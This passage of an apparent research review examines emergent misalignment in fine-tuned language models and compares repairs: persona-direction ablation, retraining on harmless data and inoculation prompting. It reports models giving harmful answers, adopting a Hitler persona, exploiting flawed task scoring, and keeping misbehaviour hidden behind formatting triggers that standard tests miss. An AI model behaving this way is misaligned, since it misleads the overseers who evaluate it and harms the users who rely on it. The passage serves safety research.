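Even the successful within-model result supports only a narrow conclusion. It concerns code in answers about something else, which is a symptom of this training but isn't harmful advice. Syed steered at the last layer, where a vector can work by making certain words less likely. Adding the direction to the original models had little effect, with the count rising from 4 to 14 in Qwen and staying at 4 in the others. The direction therefore affects a tendency that fine-tuning has already created, but can't create much of it alone.

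### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf avoided one weakness of the earlier work by finding his target before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the reply was the same, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. From these differences he extracted a few directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped far more than random ones would.

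When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made it misbehave in up to 45.4% of answers, and the rate rose with the amount added. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

These are some of the most specific results in the literature, but the repair also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. If the model never learned to give bad advice, it had nothing to generalise, so we can't conclude from the fall to 0% that the directions cause a narrow lesson to spread. That conclusion would require a repaired model that still gives bad advice on the trained subject but behaves well elsewhere. All of Nadaf's evidence comes from one model.

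The timing of the repair mattered too. Three attempts to remove the tendency by editing the weights after training all failed. In the most precise attempt, about 97% of the pattern formed again inside the directions the edit had cleared. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also acts during training, by penalising the model when selected persona features become stronger. The paper tests this method across several subjects and random seeds, but the protection is limited when fine-tuning is prolonged.

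### Further training on harmless data

Wang's team trained a GPT-4o model on insecure code, then repaired it by training it on secure code. After 120 examples, the rate of misalignment was 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5%. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) also reports that this kind of realignment carries over broadly from one task to another.

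Such a repair doesn't identify a mechanism, because the good answers could have weakened the toxic persona, strengthened the assistant's ordinary identity or built something new on top of the old behaviour. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health examples seem to have suppressed the spread of the misbehaviour more than its source.

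Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a model's rapid recovery from misalignment, and its resistance to being misaligned again, depended largely on the length of the training answers rather than the quality of the advice. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered after about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

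Standard tests can also miss misalignment that remains after the repair. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models then almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template like those in the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without the template.

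The difference was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single fine-tuning run. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o was misaligned in less than 0.4% of ordinary answers and in 22.3% of answers with the Python template. The misbehaviour was as broad in content as before, but it now depended on the form of the question. They call this conditional misalignment.

Their result may explain why the models in Wang's experiments passed every misalignment test when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the toxic persona feature had become noticeably more active. The feature may not be enough to cause misbehaviour. It is also possible that the misbehaviour was there but the questions did not bring it out, since Dubiński's team found misalignment under the Python template in models trained on 5% insecure code.

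The problem also occurs outside small experiments. Dubiński and colleagues describe a 2025 study of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, in which models had learned to exploit flaws in how their coding tasks were scored. Safety training on chat prompts removed the resulting misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked on longer tasks by themselves.

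### Changing the training prompt

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the training data and adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour. In Tan's experiments, every insecure answer in training followed the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which the researchers removed before testing the model. Training with the prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, unpopular tastes and examples of cheating on tests. Unlike Nadaf's method, it did not stop the models from learning the narrow behaviour. The results were similar in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

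Their explanation is that the prompt makes a malicious answer less surprising, so the model has less reason to change its behaviour in general. Their controls support part of this explanation. A prompt that described the flaws in the code worked, but a similar prompt that mentioned code but not the flaws did not. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, so its effect depended on what the model had learned about Bob. A parallel test with Alice, who wrote in capital letters, worked less well.

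Inoculation may change when the model misbehaves more than whether it can. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code brought the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which harmless-looking answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the format of the training data. When they trained it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", in nine of ten runs the model almost never called itself Hitler. But with the same prompt at test time, it did so nearly every time. A prompt with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in some runs.

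*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when it produces activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Developers who know the inoculation prompt could use this to choose test prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses additional training to try to keep the behaviour from returning, and tests each model with and without the original prompt.

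The size of the remaining problem depends on how developers train the model. In one of Dubiński's experiments, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In another, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1.

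### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues doubt that personas explain emergent misalignment. They took 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to that data. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before the narrow fine-tuning.

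Li's team argues that distance shouldn't matter if the models had simply become evil characters. Models that it instructed to be evil showed almost no such correlation on average (−0.08), but the results varied widely between models. In Olmo the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, whereas in Gemma it was +0.69 with the evil prompt. The correlation after fine-tuning also fits a persona that appears mainly in contexts like the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own findings. Distance predicts where a model will misbehave, but it doesn't identify the internal change that causes the misbehaviour.

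*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines another proposal, that the model may lose some of its ability to keep different characters apart. To distinguish this from a shift toward a harmful character, the paper suggests fine-tuning on harmful data while also training the model to answer questionnaires in many characters' voices as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the characters stayed distinct, the loss of that ability wouldn't be necessary for the broad misbehaviour.

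Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that rates of emergent misalignment change substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. These rates also don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one and also measures ability, coherence and refusals.

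### What agreement between the repairs is worth

Several unrelated methods reduce emergent misalignment, and most are at least compatible with the persona explanation. This agreement is stronger evidence if the methods could have failed separately. Suppose an explanation has a 0.5 probability of being right, and each of three repairs has a 0.9 chance of working if it is right and a 0.5 chance if it is wrong. If the repairs succeed or fail independently in each case, three successes raise the probability to 0.85. If they share a side effect that makes them always succeed or fail together, three successes raise it only to 0.64, the same as one success.

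Steering against a persona, training on harmless answers and changing the training prompt can all make ordinary, careful replies more likely in ordinary conversations. Researchers tested most of these repairs on the same few questions, which contain no hints of the training data. A repair that confined the misbehaviour to coding questions would pass these tests, whether or not it had changed a persona. Dubiński's tests with such hints are therefore more informative than another successful test on the standard questions.

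Some of the evidence is harder to attribute to a shared side effect. Steering can make a model misbehave with no fine-tuning or repair, and Nadaf's random directions and Tan's placebo prompt controlled for some general disturbances. Together, these results make it likely that models already represent bad characters before the harmful fine-tuning, and that strengthening those representations can cause broad misbehaviour. They don't establish that the same representations mediate the effect in every model and dataset, and Li's results on the misalignment direction are evidence against a single direction doing so.

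Researchers could test the persona explanation in a model that seems repaired but still misbehaves under a trigger. They would run the same question with and without the trigger and measure the persona features each time. Then they would keep the trigger but set the persona features to their strength without the trigger, and change random features by the same amount as a control. If only the persona change stopped the misbehaviour, the misbehaviour would depend on those features in that context. If it continued, the repaired model would have another way to produce it, even if steering against the persona had worked well on the standard questions.
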